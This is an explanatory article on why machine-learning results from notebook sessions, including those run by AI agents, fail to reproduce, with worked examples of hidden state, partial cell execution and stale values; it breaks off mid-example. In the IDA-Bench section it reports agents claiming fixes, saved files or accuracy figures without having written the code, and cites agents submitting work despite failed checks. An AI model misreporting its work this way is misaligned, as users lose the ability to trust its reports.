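# Reproducibility failures in machine-learning code written by AI agents in notebook sessions

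## What is a notebook session, and when is a result from it reproducible?

A computational notebook is a document that combines code, explanatory text and the code's results. Data analysts and machine-learning researchers like notebooks because they can write a few lines, run them and look at the output before writing more. By far the most common kind is the Jupyter notebook, usually containing Python. Language models now work in the same way. The model writes a piece of code, other software runs it, and the model reads the output before continuing.

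Work in a notebook session can produce a silent error, which is a wrong result that arrives with no exception, warning or other sign of failure. A number may depend on a step that is no longer in the code, or on a step that ran twice when it should have run once. It may also come from code that computes the same wrong quantity every time. The usual first check is to rerun the code and see whether it gives the same result. How much that check can catch depends on what the notebook file contains and what it leaves out.

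### Cells, the kernel and the saved file

The code in a notebook is divided into cells, each of which runs as a unit. Running a cell sends its code to the kernel, a process that executes the code and holds the resulting variables in memory. According to Project Jupyter's official documentation, *The Jupyter Notebook*, an open notebook connects to exactly one kernel, which stays active even after the user closes the browser window. All cells share the kernel's variables, so if one cell sets `rate = 0.1`, any cell that runs later can read `rate`, even if it appears earlier in the notebook. A session is the time from when a kernel starts until it restarts or shuts down, at which point its variables are lost.

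Each time a cell runs, the kernel gives it a number, the execution count, which Jupyter displays in brackets beside the code. Siddik, Li and Bezemer (2025) point out in *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* that this number reflects only the most recent execution, so running the cell again overwrites it. In nbformat, the official file format, the notebook file stores each code cell's source code, outputs, execution count and some display settings, but not the variables.

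The format also doesn't tie an output to the code above it. If a user runs a cell, rewrites it and saves without rerunning it, the file will hold new code above an old output. Such an output is stale, meaning that the code or data it came from has since changed.

Users can also run cells in any order, so they can change the colour of a plot without reloading data that took forty minutes to load. Huang, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks*, watched 20 scientists at their own work and concluded that this freedom helps exploration, particularly where code is slow, but harms correctness and reproducibility.

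The drawback is hidden state, meaning values in the kernel that the notebook's current code, run in order, would not produce. Deleting a cell is enough to create it, because the effects of the deleted code persist (*Plainbook*, 2026). In *Understanding and improving the quality and reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks*, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2021) trace hidden state to removed cells, edited cells and cells that ran more than once. For example, if one cell sets a counter to 0 and the next adds 1, running them once in order gives 1. If the user runs the second cell twice, the counter is 2, and the code doesn't show why.

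### How an agent works in a session

An agent here is a language model that repeatedly writes code, has it run, reads the output and decides what to do next. The harness is the software that runs the model's code, returns the output and sets limits. The agent works from a transcript, the ordered record of code, outputs and errors that it can read.

*I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness of this kind, built for agents that call outside tools by writing Python. The agent's first piece of code creates a single store of variables, and every later cell in the same task reuses it. The harness appends each cell, output and error to the transcript in the order of execution. The runtime is persistent, meaning that variables survive from one agent step to the next. In a stateless runtime, every step starts with no variables, so the agent must recompute its intermediate results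 or copy them through the conversation text. A drawback of persistence is that when a cell stops at an error, changes already made to the variables remain (partial execution).

An agent reads the session's transcript and does not see the kernel's memory directly. If a cell builds a table of 50,000 rows and prints nothing, the transcript contains the code that built the table but not the table's contents. The agent has to infer the contents or write another cell to inspect them.

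Some designers of agent tools already treat hidden dependence on earlier cells as a hazard. *SolutionsX*, a 2026 project on code for supergravity calculations, includes a tool that lets an agent drive one long-lived kernel, with each submission acting as a cell. Because a result from that kernel "may silently depend on everything that kernel evaluated before it", the project also includes a separate reporting tool that works from a fresh kernel and attaches the transcript for the user to audit. *SolutionsX* gives this as a reason for the design but does not count how often the problem arises.

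The word "session" has a second meaning in writing about agents. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses "run or session" for one execution of the agent's loop, from the initial prompt to the final answer. If the agent restarts its kernel twice during a run, that run contains three kernel sessions.

### Three records that can disagree

Suppose an agent writes a notebook with three cells:

```python
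# Cell 1
scores = [10, 20, 30]

# Cell 2
scores = [s * 2 for s in scores]

# Cell 3
print(sum(scores) / len(scores))
```

The agent runs the cells in order, and cell 3 prints 40.0. It then decides the factor should have been 3, so it edits and reruns cell 2 but not cell 3. `scores` already held the doubled values, so the edited cell triples those, and the list becomes 60, 120, 180. Python raises no exception because every line is valid.

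| Record | Contents after the last step | Mean of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Saved notebook | Cell 2 with a factor of 3; the old output under cell 3 | 40.0 |
| Kernel's memory | 60, 120, 180 | 120.0 |
| Agent's transcript | Four runs: cells 1, 2 and 3, then the edited cell 2 | 40.0 as last printed; 120.0 if one works through all four runs |

None of them shows the intended mean, 60.0. If the agent's next cell trains a model on `scores`, the model is trained on values six times the originals. If the agent writes its summary from the last printed output, it reports 40.0.

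The execution counts in the saved file are a clue that the notebook may have hidden state. From top to bottom they are 1, 4, 3, so the number 2 is missing and the second cell ran after the third. But as Pimentel and colleagues point out, a gap in the numbering can come from a cell whose code changed nothing in memory, so gaps show that a notebook is susceptible to hidden state but don't confirm that it has any.

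Checking whether the result is reproducible requires a clean run, which means restarting the kernel and running every cell once from top to bottom. *Plainbook* describes this as a chain of states, in which the first cell starts from an empty state and each later cell starts from the state the previous cell produced. *FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) calls a notebook's recorded outputs consistent when they match those of a clean run of its current code. If the code draws random numbers, many clean runs are possible, and matching one of them is enough. The example is not consistent, because the file records 40.0 and a clean run prints 60.0. A clean run after every edit would keep the outputs consistent, but each run can take minutes to hours when a notebook loads large data or trains a model.

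If cell 2 had stored its result in a new variable, `scaled = [s * 3 for s in scores]`, running it a second time would have changed nothing. This would have made the cell idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether it runs once or several times.

### Running, repeating and being right

People use "reproducible" loosely to mean that code runs from start to finish, that it gives the same result again, or that the result is right. A clean run tests whether the code finishes, and comparing its outputs with the saved ones tests whether the result repeats, but neither is much evidence that the result is right.

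A reproducible result can still be wrong, as a small change to the three-cell notebook shows. Suppose the agent leaves cell 2 alone and adds its correction as a fourth cell that multiplies `scores` by 3, followed by a fifth that prints the mean. The notebook now contains everything that ran, in order, and a clean run finishes without error and prints 120.0 every time. The notebook is output consistent and the kernel contains no hidden state, but the answer is still twice what it should be. The complete record has only made the mistake reproducible. This is some improvement, because a reader can now find the mistake in the notebook, but only by reading the code.

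A result can fail to repeat even when hidden state is not involved. Hossain, Koop and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks*, list randomness, changed library versions and different computing environments among the reasons the same code can give different outputs. Because some of the differences are trivial, they score the similarity of two outputs between 0 and 1 and accept decimal numbers that differ by no more than about a billionth.

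There is direct evidence that the third question is hard for agents. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (May 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce published claims in that field, and the best system succeeded on about half of the tasks. In some tasks the agents already had the original research materials, but they still had difficulty judging whether existing outputs supported the claim. The study concluded that reproducibility is a problem of interpretation as well as execution.

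Restarting the agent from the same files may produce different code, because a language model's choices involve chance. *Inference after coding agents* explains that each new run is in effect a fresh random draw. One can check separately, without the agent, whether the first run's code still gives the same answer.

### Notebooks written by people

The large studies of notebook reproducibility cover notebooks written by people. In the classic one, *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), Pimentel, Murta and colleagues collected about 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and tried to execute the 863,878 Python notebooks whose execution counts gave a single clear order. Of these, 24.11% ran without error and 4.03% gave the same results as their saved outputs, so most of the notebooks that ran gave different results.

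Part of that gap came from the method. The comparison was character by character, so a printed date or memory address was enough to make a notebook fail. In their 2021 extension, Pimentel and colleagues reported 26.09% and 4.90% for the same procedure. When they installed a wider set of packages, ran the cells from top to bottom and ignored superficial differences, the share with the same results rose to 15.04%. That may be too high, because the comparison also ignored differences between images, but it is nearly four times the 4.03% that the 2019 study found in much the same collection of notebooks.

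Signs of hidden-state risk are common in notebooks, but the recorded causes of failure are mostly more mundane. In the 2019 study, 36.36% of the notebooks with a clear execution order had cells out of order, and 76.90% had gaps in the numbering. Missing packages stopped 29.23% of executions, and missing data files stopped 12.59%. Undefined names, the error to expect when a variable existed only in the author's kernel, stopped 14.53%. That last figure is partly an artefact of the order in which the cells were run, since the 2021 extension found far fewer such errors when it ran them from top to bottom.

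Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025), in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, found that only 18.5% of 42,546 popular GitHub notebooks ran. Missing modules accounted for 67.7% of the failures, missing files for 13.1% and undefined names for 1.2%. The 1.2% is not the rate of hidden state, because the study counted only the error that first halted each notebook. A notebook that stops at an import in its first cell never reaches an undefined name in its sixth. In one of the study's cases, a deep-learning tutorial first failed because a module was missing. After the researchers installed it, the notebook failed again on a function called `softmax` that it never defined. The saved output was valid, so the function must have existed in the author's kernel. The count would also miss hidden state that changes a number without raising an error.

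The most recent large study comes from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Jin, Wang and Nie (2026), in *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, reran 12,106 notebooks from 75 competitions and classed 3,171 of them, or 26%, as reproducible. They included only notebooks that had run successfully on Kaggle, earned a score and used no outside data, which avoids many of the missing-file problems in the GitHub studies. They attribute the failures mainly to ageing software environments. In one example, a newer version of the XGBoost library rejected class labels that started at 1 instead of 0. Yet when they installed library versions from the time of each submission, the share of reproducible notebooks fell to 12%. The reconstructed environments were approximate and introduced new failures, so this drop does not rule out library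 changes as a cause, but it does show that installing old library versions is not enough by itself to reproduce an old result.

The Kaggle figure of 26% should not be read as an improvement on the 5% from GitHub, because Jin and colleagues compared competition scores and ignored the outputs of individual cells. They counted a notebook as reproducible if a statistical test over repeated runs found no difference from the original score or, where the score never varied, if it came within 10% of the original. Their results also show that running without error is different from reproducing a score. Of the 3,171 reproducible notebooks, 1,900 raised an error, which can happen when a plotting cell fails and the predictions do not depend on it. Of the 1,907 notebooks that ran without error, 636 failed to reproduce their score.

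The nearest counterpart for agents is *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), which tried to run each of 300 complete projects from three leading agents in a clean environment, using only the dependencies and instructions the agent had supplied. It calls the outcome a "severe reproducibility crisis". The test shows whether agents declare the packages their code needs, but a project could pass it and still print a different number from the one the agent reported.

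## What is left behind when a cell fails partway?

Python runs the statements in a cell one at a time. If the fifth statement raises an error, Python skips the rest of the cell, and Jupyter does not undo what the first four did.

Python parses the whole cell before running any of it, so a syntax error such as a missing bracket leaves nothing behind. A misspelled name is valid syntax, so it causes an error only when Python reaches that line, after the lines above it have run.

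When Python runs `x = f(y)`, it computes `f(y)` before assigning the result to `x`, so if `f(y)` raises an error, the assignment never happens. If `x` had no value before, the next cell that uses it will stop with an undefined-name error. But if `x` already had a value, later cells can go on using the old value with no sign that anything is wrong.

A failed cell can leave behind data that has changed when it shouldn't have, or a name that still has its old value when it should have a new one.

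### A column transformed twice

Suppose an agent wants to predict who will repay a loan and has loaded a training table and a test table. A few very large incomes dominate the data, so the agent replaces each income with its logarithm, adding 1 first so that an income of zero causes no trouble:

```python
# Cell 4
train["income"] = np.log(1 + train["income"])
print(train["incme"].mean())
test["income"] = np.log(1 + test["income"])
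```

The first line works, and an income of 50,000 in the training table becomes log(50,001), or 10.82. The second line raises an error because the table has no column named `incme`, so the third line doesn't run. The agent reads the error, corrects the spelling and reruns the whole cell. The first line now takes the logarithm of a logarithm, so 10.82 becomes log(11.82), or 2.47. The third line runs for the first time, so the test table gets the transformation only once.

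| Point in the session | 50,000 in the training table | 50,000 in the test table |
|---|---|---|
| Before cell 4 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| After the failed run | 10.82 | 50,000 |
| After the corrected rerun | 2.47 | 10.82 |
| After a clean run of the corrected code | 10.82 | 10.82 |

The rerun raises no error, but its effect on a model can be severe. Incomes from 20,000 to 200,000 now lie between 2.39 and 2.58 in the training table, and between 9.90 and 12.21 in the test table. A decision-tree model splits incomes at thresholds learned from the training table, and every income in the test table is now above all of those thresholds.

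The usual check, measuring accuracy on held-out data, would probably miss this mistake. If the agent holds out part of the training table after cell 4, the incomes in that part have also had the logarithm taken twice. This keeps the incomes in the same order, and decision trees depend almost entirely on order, so the estimated accuracy will be about the same as without the mistake, and the agent would go on to submit bad predictions.

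The saved notebook contains little trace of what happened. The rerun replaces the error message with ordinary output, and the failed run leaves only a gap in the execution counts. The printed mean of about 2.5 is a clue only to a reader who knows that the logarithm of a typical income is nearer 11. The transcript includes both runs. A clean run would also expose the mistake, because the printed mean would change.

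The agent had safer options. It could have run only the lines that had not yet taken effect, or reloaded the tables before rerunning the cell. It could also have kept the cell idempotent by writing the result to a new column, such as `log_income`.

People also rerun cells that have failed partway. Huang and colleagues watched a scientist whose loop over a table stopped with an error. The scientist reran the cell to see the error again, and the loop failed on its first iteration because the first run had already changed the data. After fifteen minutes, the scientist asked the interviewer for help and learned that the fix was to reload the table, correct the loop and run it again. The scientist was lucky that the second run also failed, because a rerun that takes the logarithm of the same values twice can finish without an error and leave wrong numbers in the table.

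Keeping a failed cell's effects can still save time. If a cell spends twenty minutes loading data and then fails on the title of a plot, the data doesn't need to be loaded again. Mao and colleagues present this as an advantage of their agent harness because the agent can recover from an error in the middle of a cell without discarding completed work. The benefit depends on the agent rerunning only what still needs to run. A harness could instead restore a saved copy of the variables after every error, but this would discard the finished work along with the unwanted changes.

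### A score from the wrong model

Leftover values can also put a true number under a false label. Suppose the agent first trains a simple baseline, a logistic regression, in cell 5 and stores it as `model`. Its accuracy on the validation data is 0.81. The agent then writes a more powerful method over the baseline's code and changes the label in cell 6 to match:

```python
# Cell 5, rewritten
model = GradientBoostingClassifier(max_dept=3).fit(X_train, y_train)

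# Cell 6
print("Gradient boosting accuracy:", model.score(X_val, y_val))
```

Cell 5 misnames the `max_depth` option, so it raises an error before training starts. Nothing new is assigned to `model`, which is still the logistic regression. If the agent overlooks the error and runs cell 6, the cell prints "Gradient boosting accuracy: 0.81", but that is the logistic regression's accuracy.

The score is a correct measurement of the wrong model. The agent may well conclude that gradient boosting brings no improvement and drop it, even though it never trained a gradient boosting model. A score identical to the baseline's should raise suspicion, but two models can easily have the same accuracy after rounding.

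A clean run does not reproduce the 0.81 because a restarted kernel has no baseline in memory. Cell 5 fails again, and if the run continues past that error, cell 6 stops with `NameError: name 'model' is not defined`. If the agent had deleted the failed cell before saving, the `NameError` would be the first error in the run.

This depends on the baseline's code no longer being in the notebook. If the baseline had its own cell and the agent deleted only the failed cell, every clean run would train the baseline, finish without an error and print 0.81 under the wrong label.

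Giving each model a different name would have avoided this. If the new model were called `boosted`, cell 6 would refer to `boosted` and fail immediately in the original session, rather than only after a kernel restart.

### How often people carry on after an error

*Why do Machine Learning Notebooks Crash?* (Wang, Meijer and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on how often people continue past a failed cell. The researchers collected 64,031 public machine-learning notebooks with error messages in their saved outputs and classified 746 of the crashes by hand. They traced 19.4% of those crashes to the way notebooks work, rather than to mistakes in the code or missing files. Most of this group came from running cells in the wrong order. The rest, 40% of the group on GitHub and 25.7% on Kaggle, came from an earlier cell that had failed and the user had not fixed before moving on.

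That is roughly 48 of the 746 crashes, or 6%. The GitHub notebooks date from March 2022 or earlier and the Kaggle ones from 2023, so this is mainly evidence about people rather than agents. The count includes only later cells that crashed because the failed cell hadn't created something they needed. It leaves out the worst cases, where an old value still exists under the same name, as in the `model` example, and the later cell runs normally.

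The researchers assigned causes by reading the notebooks without running them. To check those causes, they tried to reproduce and fix 30 of the Kaggle crashes. They succeeded with 20, and in 18 of those the cause matched the one they had assigned. They wrote that the main difficulty was tracking in their heads what the kernel contained. An agent that works from a transcript has to track the kernel's contents in much the same way.

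### Agents and failed cells in IDA-Bench

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) document a case involving agents in *IDA-Bench*, which tests data analysis over many rounds of instruction. They built 25 tasks from Kaggle notebooks uploaded in the 90 days before May 2025, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. A second language model plays a user who knows the data and gives instructions one step at a time. The agent writes Python, which a sandbox runs in a persistent runtime, and must finally save its predictions to `submission.csv`. It succeeds if they score at least as well as those from the human notebook.

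In a task about bank subscriptions, the agent DeepSeek-V3 wrote a block of code to rebalance its training data and then save its preprocessor (the object that prepares raw data for the model) to a file. The rebalancing line raised an error because the column to predict contained missing values, so the line that saved the file never ran. Several turns later, the agent tried to load the file, which did not exist.

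Li and colleagues write that when a block fails halfway, the agent sometimes assumes that all of it completed, and later code refers to variables or functions that don't exist. They call this a cascading error from partial execution. They give one example and no count, so their example shows that agents do this but not how often.

This failure was at least visible, because loading a missing file raises an error. If an earlier attempt had left a file with the same name, the agent would have loaded an outdated preprocessor without any warning. A clean run might not have revealed that either, because restarting the kernel does not delete files from disk.

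All six models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved greatly since, so the overall results are not estimates of today's failure rates.

| Agent | Valid submissions | Matched or beat the human notebook | Average pieces of code per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 40% | 8.96 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 96% | 40% | 7.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 24% | 12.32 |
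| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 40% | 11.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 12% | 12.16 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12% | 4% | 1.08 |

The reasons for invalid submissions included files the agent never created, wrong data types, misnamed columns and running out of time. Li and colleagues also mention agents that ignored an error message in the console, but only as an example under "other reasons", so they give no separate rate for it.

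Most of the invalid submissions probably had little to do with cells failing partway. With 25 tasks per agent, the percentages amount to 35 invalid submissions, and 22 of them came from o3, which averaged about one piece of code per run and so had few cells that could fail. In a task on Australian weather, o3 reported an accuracy of 0.87 and a full breakdown of right and wrong predictions without having written any code.

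In a more relevant case, DeepSeek-R1 referred in its reasoning to an error about mismatched column names and worked out a sensible fix. It then reported that it had resolved the problem and saved the submission, but it had written no code to do either. The simulated user read only the agent's summaries, so it could not have noticed.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes similar behaviour outside data analysis, in agents that repair bugs in software projects and submit their changes despite visible exceptions or failed checks. The examples come from runs of GPT-4o, an older model, and the researchers selected runs that showed this behaviour, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it happens either. Still, they are a reason to doubt that an agent will deal with an error just because it is printed in the transcript.

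### Training that continues from a crash

Repeated training is harder to spot than a repeated logarithm, because a second round of training looks just like ordinary training. *CRANE-LLM* (Wang, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated example in PyTorch, a neural-network library. After the notebook loads data and builds a network, the next cell trains the network and then tests it on validation data. During training, a call to `optimizer.step()` adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error. The validation code then crashes because its input has the wrong dimensions, but the weights stay adjusted. If the developer corrects the validation code and reruns only that cell, the optimizer adjusts the weights a second time.

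The arithmetic is easy to follow for a network with one weight, *w*. Let its error be (*w* − 3)², so that the gradient is 2(*w* − 3), and let each step subtract a tenth of the gradient. Starting from *w* = 0:

- The step before the crash gives 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6.
- The step in the rerun gives 0.6 − 0.1 × (−4.8) = 1.08.

A clean run of the corrected code takes one step and ends at 0.6. The error is smallest at *w* = 3, so the extra step improved the model here, but in a real network it might help or harm. Either way, the code describes one round of training and the model has had two. Nobody can reproduce the model from the notebook, and if the agent compares it with another network that trained without a crash, the comparison is unfair.

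Wang and colleagues' claim that the only way to recover is to restart the kernel and rerun all the earlier cells seems too strong. In their example, rebuilding the network and its optimizer would provide fresh weights, just as reloading one table was enough for the scientist with the failed loop. But a restart is safer when the earlier cells are quick to rerun, because a partial repair requires knowing exactly which objects the failed cell changed.

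The CRANE-LLM paper also states that about 74% of real-world notebooks contain cells that can corrupt the kernel's variables, citing an early version of the FlowBook paper. FlowBook flags cells that are unsafe to rerun, so this figure is not a crash rate. Freund and colleagues tested FlowBook on notebooks they had selected partly for running without error. A flagged cell causes the damage described here only if it fails after changing a variable and someone then reruns it.

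### Predicting a crash before the cell runs

If a cell is going to crash, the best time to find out is before its first line has changed anything. CRANE-LLM is a tool that attempts this by giving a language model information from the kernel as well as the code. It works in three steps:

1. It parses the cell that is about to run and lists the variables, functions and attributes that the cell refers to.
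2. It looks these up in the kernel and writes a short summary of each relevant object. For a table this includes the type and range of values in each column, for up to 20 columns by default. For an array it includes the dimensions and whether any values are missing. Some data sources use up their contents as a program reads them, so for these the tool records only descriptive information.
3. It sends the summaries to a language model, together with the cells that have already run, in order, and the cell that is about to run. The model explains its reasoning and then answers whether the cell will crash.

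The kernel summaries matter because code often doesn't show the shape of the data. In one notebook, a cell applied a trained model to a test table. The training and test data both came from external files, so the code didn't show how many columns either had. Given only the code, GPT-5 predicted no crash. The kernel summary showed that the model had been trained on 58 columns and that the test table had 53. When GPT-5 also had this summary, it correctly predicted the crash.

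The test cases came from *JunoBench* (Wang, Nilsson and colleagues, 2025), a collection by largely the same group. They gathered 111 crashing notebooks from Kaggle and wrote a corrected version of each. They accepted a notebook only if they could make the same cell fail with the same error as in the original, and they tried 267 to get the 111. Twenty of the crashes came from running cells out of order, for example rerunning a cell that deletes a column and then looking for the column again.

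Wang and colleagues tested CRANE-LLM with three language models on all 222 notebooks, half of which crash. They asked each model five times per notebook and took the majority answer. They then repeated the test without the kernel summaries. The table gives the percentage accuracy, first for predicting a crash and correctly explaining its cause, then for the prediction alone.

| Model | Prediction and cause, code only | Prediction and cause, with kernel summaries | Prediction alone, code only | Prediction alone, with kernel summaries |
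|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 63.1 | 72.5 | 69.8 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.9 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 80.6 |

Kernel information raised accuracy by 7.2 to 9.4 percentage points when the models also had to identify the cause, and the gain was statistically significant for all three models. The gains for the prediction alone were smaller, at 4 to 8 points, and significant only for Qwen. These smaller gains are more relevant to an agent deciding whether to run a cell, since it mainly needs the prediction. The cause is more useful for fixing the cell.

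The summaries helped least with crashes caused by running cells in the wrong order or skipping them. Many of these crashes involve a variable that no earlier cell has created, which a model can detect from the list of executed code.

The best result came from GPT-5 with kernel information, which correctly predicted 88 of the 111 crashes but also gave false alarms for about 20 of the 111 corrected notebooks. In ordinary work far fewer than half of all cells crash, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings. If 50 cells in every 1,000 crashed and the error rates stayed the same, the tool would give about 40 correct warnings and 171 false ones. The real share of false warnings may be lower, because the corrected notebooks differ only slightly from crashing ones and are probably harder to judge than ordinary code. But an agent that investigated every warning could still spend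 much of its time on cells that were fine.

Each GPT-5 query took 1.6 seconds on average. By comparing query time with the time to rerun all the earlier cells, Wang and colleagues estimate a net saving of 1,103 seconds across the 111 crashing notebooks, or about ten seconds each. They consider this conservative because JunoBench uses reduced datasets and shorter training. However, they assume that every crash would otherwise require a complete rerun, which is not always true, as the PyTorch example shows. Prediction is most useful when a crash comes late in a long-running cell. In one notebook, a network trained for 82 seconds before the cell crashed, and CRANE-LLM predicted the crash within two seconds.

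None of this directly measures how well the tool would work for agents. The JunoBench notebooks came from Kaggle users, and the language models judged the code but did not write it or decide what to do after a warning. JunoBench also excludes silent errors by design and balances its cases across libraries, so its mix of crashes doesn't reflect how common each kind is in practice.

In the income example, a warning would have to come before the first run of cell 4, while the incomes were still intact. The kernel summary would list a column named `income` and none named `incme`, which should be enough to predict the crash. Before the rerun it would be too late, because "no crash" would be the correct prediction for the corrected cell, even though running it would ruin the data.

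## How do reruns, edits and reused names change later results?

A session can produce a wrong final number even when every cell runs without an error, usually because of hidden state. These mistakes are harder to notice than those that follow a crash, because the transcript has no error message to prompt a second look.

### Changes that build on themselves

A cell that reads a variable and then overwrites it may start from a different value each time it runs. Suppose a table has 100 rows for each year from 2010 to 2024, and an agent keeps only the recent ones:

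```python
# Cell 2
train = train[train["year"] >= 2020]
```

This leaves 500 rows. To see whether older data would help, the agent then changes 2020 to 2015 and reruns the cell. A clean run would keep 1,000 rows, but in this session the rows from 2015 to 2019 are already gone, so the table still has 500. The next model trains on the same data as the last one and gets about the same score. The agent may conclude that five more years of data make no difference.

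An engineer's blog post, *Notebooks Are Lying to You*, illustrates this with a sales table. An analyst filters the table to North America, then changes the filter to EMEA (Europe, the Middle East and Africa) and reruns it. The post calls the result plausible, but no sale belongs to both regions, so the second filter would leave an empty table. Overlapping filters, like the two years above, are more dangerous because the result looks normal.

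Multiplications compound when a cell is rerun, as with the scores that were doubled and then tripled. In a similar example from Freund and colleagues, a scientist changes the calibration factor for air-quality readings from 1.8 to 1.85 and reruns the cell, so the readings are multiplied by both factors.

Lu, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Reactive Notebooks Fail to React?*, found the same structure in a notebook from a machine-learning conference paper. One cell sets a constant to 1, repeats every item in the dataset that many times and stores the result under the original name. The researchers changed the constant to 3 and reran the cell without reloading the data. They count this as a failure, although the data should still be correct, because the first run, with the constant at 1, left the dataset unchanged. Changing the constant from 3 to 2 and rerunning the cell again would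 give six copies of each item instead of two.

Some lines of code are harmless to rerun, but others that look much like them change the data every time. Freund and colleagues give an example of each. Rerunning `df = df.dropna()` has no effect because the first run already removed the rows with missing values, whereas `train = pd.concat([train, extra])` adds more rows on every run.

### Two hundred rows appended three times

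An agent has a training table of 1,000 rows and a file with 200 extra ones. It appends the extra rows in cell 2, then reruns that cell twice while adjusting a line that prints a summary. All three runs succeed. The agent removes the print line and, without running cell 2 again, splits the table at random into 80% for training and 20% for validation. The saved notebook contains this code:

```python
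# Cell 1, execution count 1
train = pd.read_csv("train.csv")    # 1,000 rows
extra = pd.read_csv("extra.csv")    # 200 rows

# Cell 2, execution count 4
train = pd.concat([train, extra])

# Cell 3, execution count 5
fit_rows, val_rows = train_test_split(train, test_size=0.2)
```

The file contains only one append, but the table in memory has 1,000 + 3 × 200 = 1,600 rows. A clean run would give 1,200. The only trace of the reruns in the file is that the execution counts jump from 1 to 4.

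Each extra row now exists in three identical copies. If one copy lands in the validation set, each of the other two has about a 20% chance of landing there too, so the chance that both do is 0.2², or about 4%. In the other 96% of cases, at least one copy is in the training set, so the model has already trained on the answer.

The validation set has 320 rows, of which about 120 are extra rows, and about 115 of those have a copy in the training set. That is 36% of the whole validation set. To see what this does to the score, assume that the model is right on 70% of new rows and always right on rows it has seen, that the extra rows are no easier than the others, and that the original data has no duplicates:

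| Runs of cell 2 | Rows in the table | Extra rows in validation | Share of those with a copy in training | Expected validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean run) | 1,200 | 40 | 0% | 70% |
| 2 | 1,400 | 80 | 80% | 77% |
| 3 | 1,600 | 120 | 96% | 81% |

The agent would report 81% accuracy for a model that gets 70% of new cases right. The model also changes, because the extra rows make up 37.5% of its data instead of 16.7%.

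Real models don't memorise perfectly, so the size of the effect varies. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) used public time-series datasets in which some test items have an exact copy in the training data, and compared the accuracy of a classifier called MiniRocket on test items with and without copies. In the traffic dataset PEMS-SF, 79 of the 173 test items had a copy. MiniRocket got all of those right and 68.1% of the others, or about 83% overall. In a dataset called Crop, it got 99.2% of the copied items right and 72.2% of the others. In PowerCons, the copies made almost no difference because MiniRocket got 99.1% of the uncopied items right anyway. The copied items might also have been easier, so the gaps may not be due to copying alone.

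In two other datasets, the classifier did worse on the repeated items because some copies had conflicting labels. A repeated append can't create such conflicts, since it copies each row with its label.

Experiments that deliberately add duplicate rows measure their effect more cleanly. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) describes one that copied a growing share of the test rows, from none to all, into the training data. Scores were inflated even when the share was low. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) covers 2,047 datasets and reports that 10% duplication raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.026 in models with a large capacity to memorise. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. These increases are modest, but they could easily change which of two similar models an agent keeps.

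Splitting the table before appending the extra rows would have kept copies from leaking into validation and distorting the score. All the copies would have been in the training set, where they would still have given the extra rows too much weight.

The same advice applies to a mistake that can happen without a rerun. Researchers with few examples of one class often add artificial ones, for instance with SMOTE, which creates new rows by blending existing ones. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) explains that doing this before the split puts information from test rows into the training data. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), more than 20 studies that predicted preterm birth had near-perfect scores that fell sharply once the data were split first. A clean run would expose the triple append but not this mistake, because the code itself has the steps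 in the wrong order.

### Values left behind by an edit

Editing a cell does nothing to the values that other cells have already computed from it. Here a model has given four customers probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and an agent flags those above a cutoff:

```python
# Cell 5
cutoff = 0.5

# Cell 6
flagged = probs > cutoff

# Cell 7
print(flagged.mean())
```

Cell 7 prints 0.5, because two of the four values are above the cutoff. The agent lowers the cutoff to 0.3 and reruns cells 5 and 7 but not cell 6. Cell 7 prints 0.5 again, so the cutoff appears to hardly matter, but a clean run would print 0.75.

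Macke, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Grained Lineage for Safer Notebook Interactions*, give an exact rule for when a value is stale. Each value has a timestamp, which is the execution count of the cell that last changed it. A value is stale if any value used to compute it has a later timestamp or is itself stale. If the three cells first ran as numbers 5, 6 and 7, the new `cutoff` has timestamp 8 and `flagged` still has 6, so `flagged` is stale. Counting values with stale inputs as stale matters in longer notebooks, where staleness can spread from a table to the features computed from it and then to the model trained on those features.

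After a function is edited, rerunning its cell and the last cell that depends on it can still give old results if a cell in between stored the old function. In Macke and colleagues' main example, a user writes a function that summarises data, puts it in a dictionary with other functions and applies them all to two tables. The user then fixes a bug in the function and reruns the cell that defines it, and then the cell that computes the summaries. The summaries don't change because the dictionary still contains the old function. A machine-learning agent might store scoring functions in a dictionary in the same way, and could then decide that its bug fix made no difference to the score.

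Macke and colleagues replayed 666 recorded notebook sessions by human users and found that in 117 (18%), the user had run a cell that used a stale value. Each session had at least 50 cell executions, and the 117 include sessions where the stale value did no harm.

People also forget to rerun the edited cell itself. One scientist whom Huang and colleagues observed edited a cell to switch to a shortened input file and save time, but never ran the cell. She kept using the full file, so each run took longer than necessary, and she created a new bug.

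### Deleted code that still has an effect

The consequences of deleting a cell depend on whether it created a variable or changed one. If it created one, the other cells keep working until the kernel restarts, and a clean run then stops with an undefined-name error. *Notebooks Are Lying to You* calls these leftovers "ghost variables". If the cell only changed a variable, a clean run finishes normally and gives a different number:

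```python
# Cell 3, later deleted
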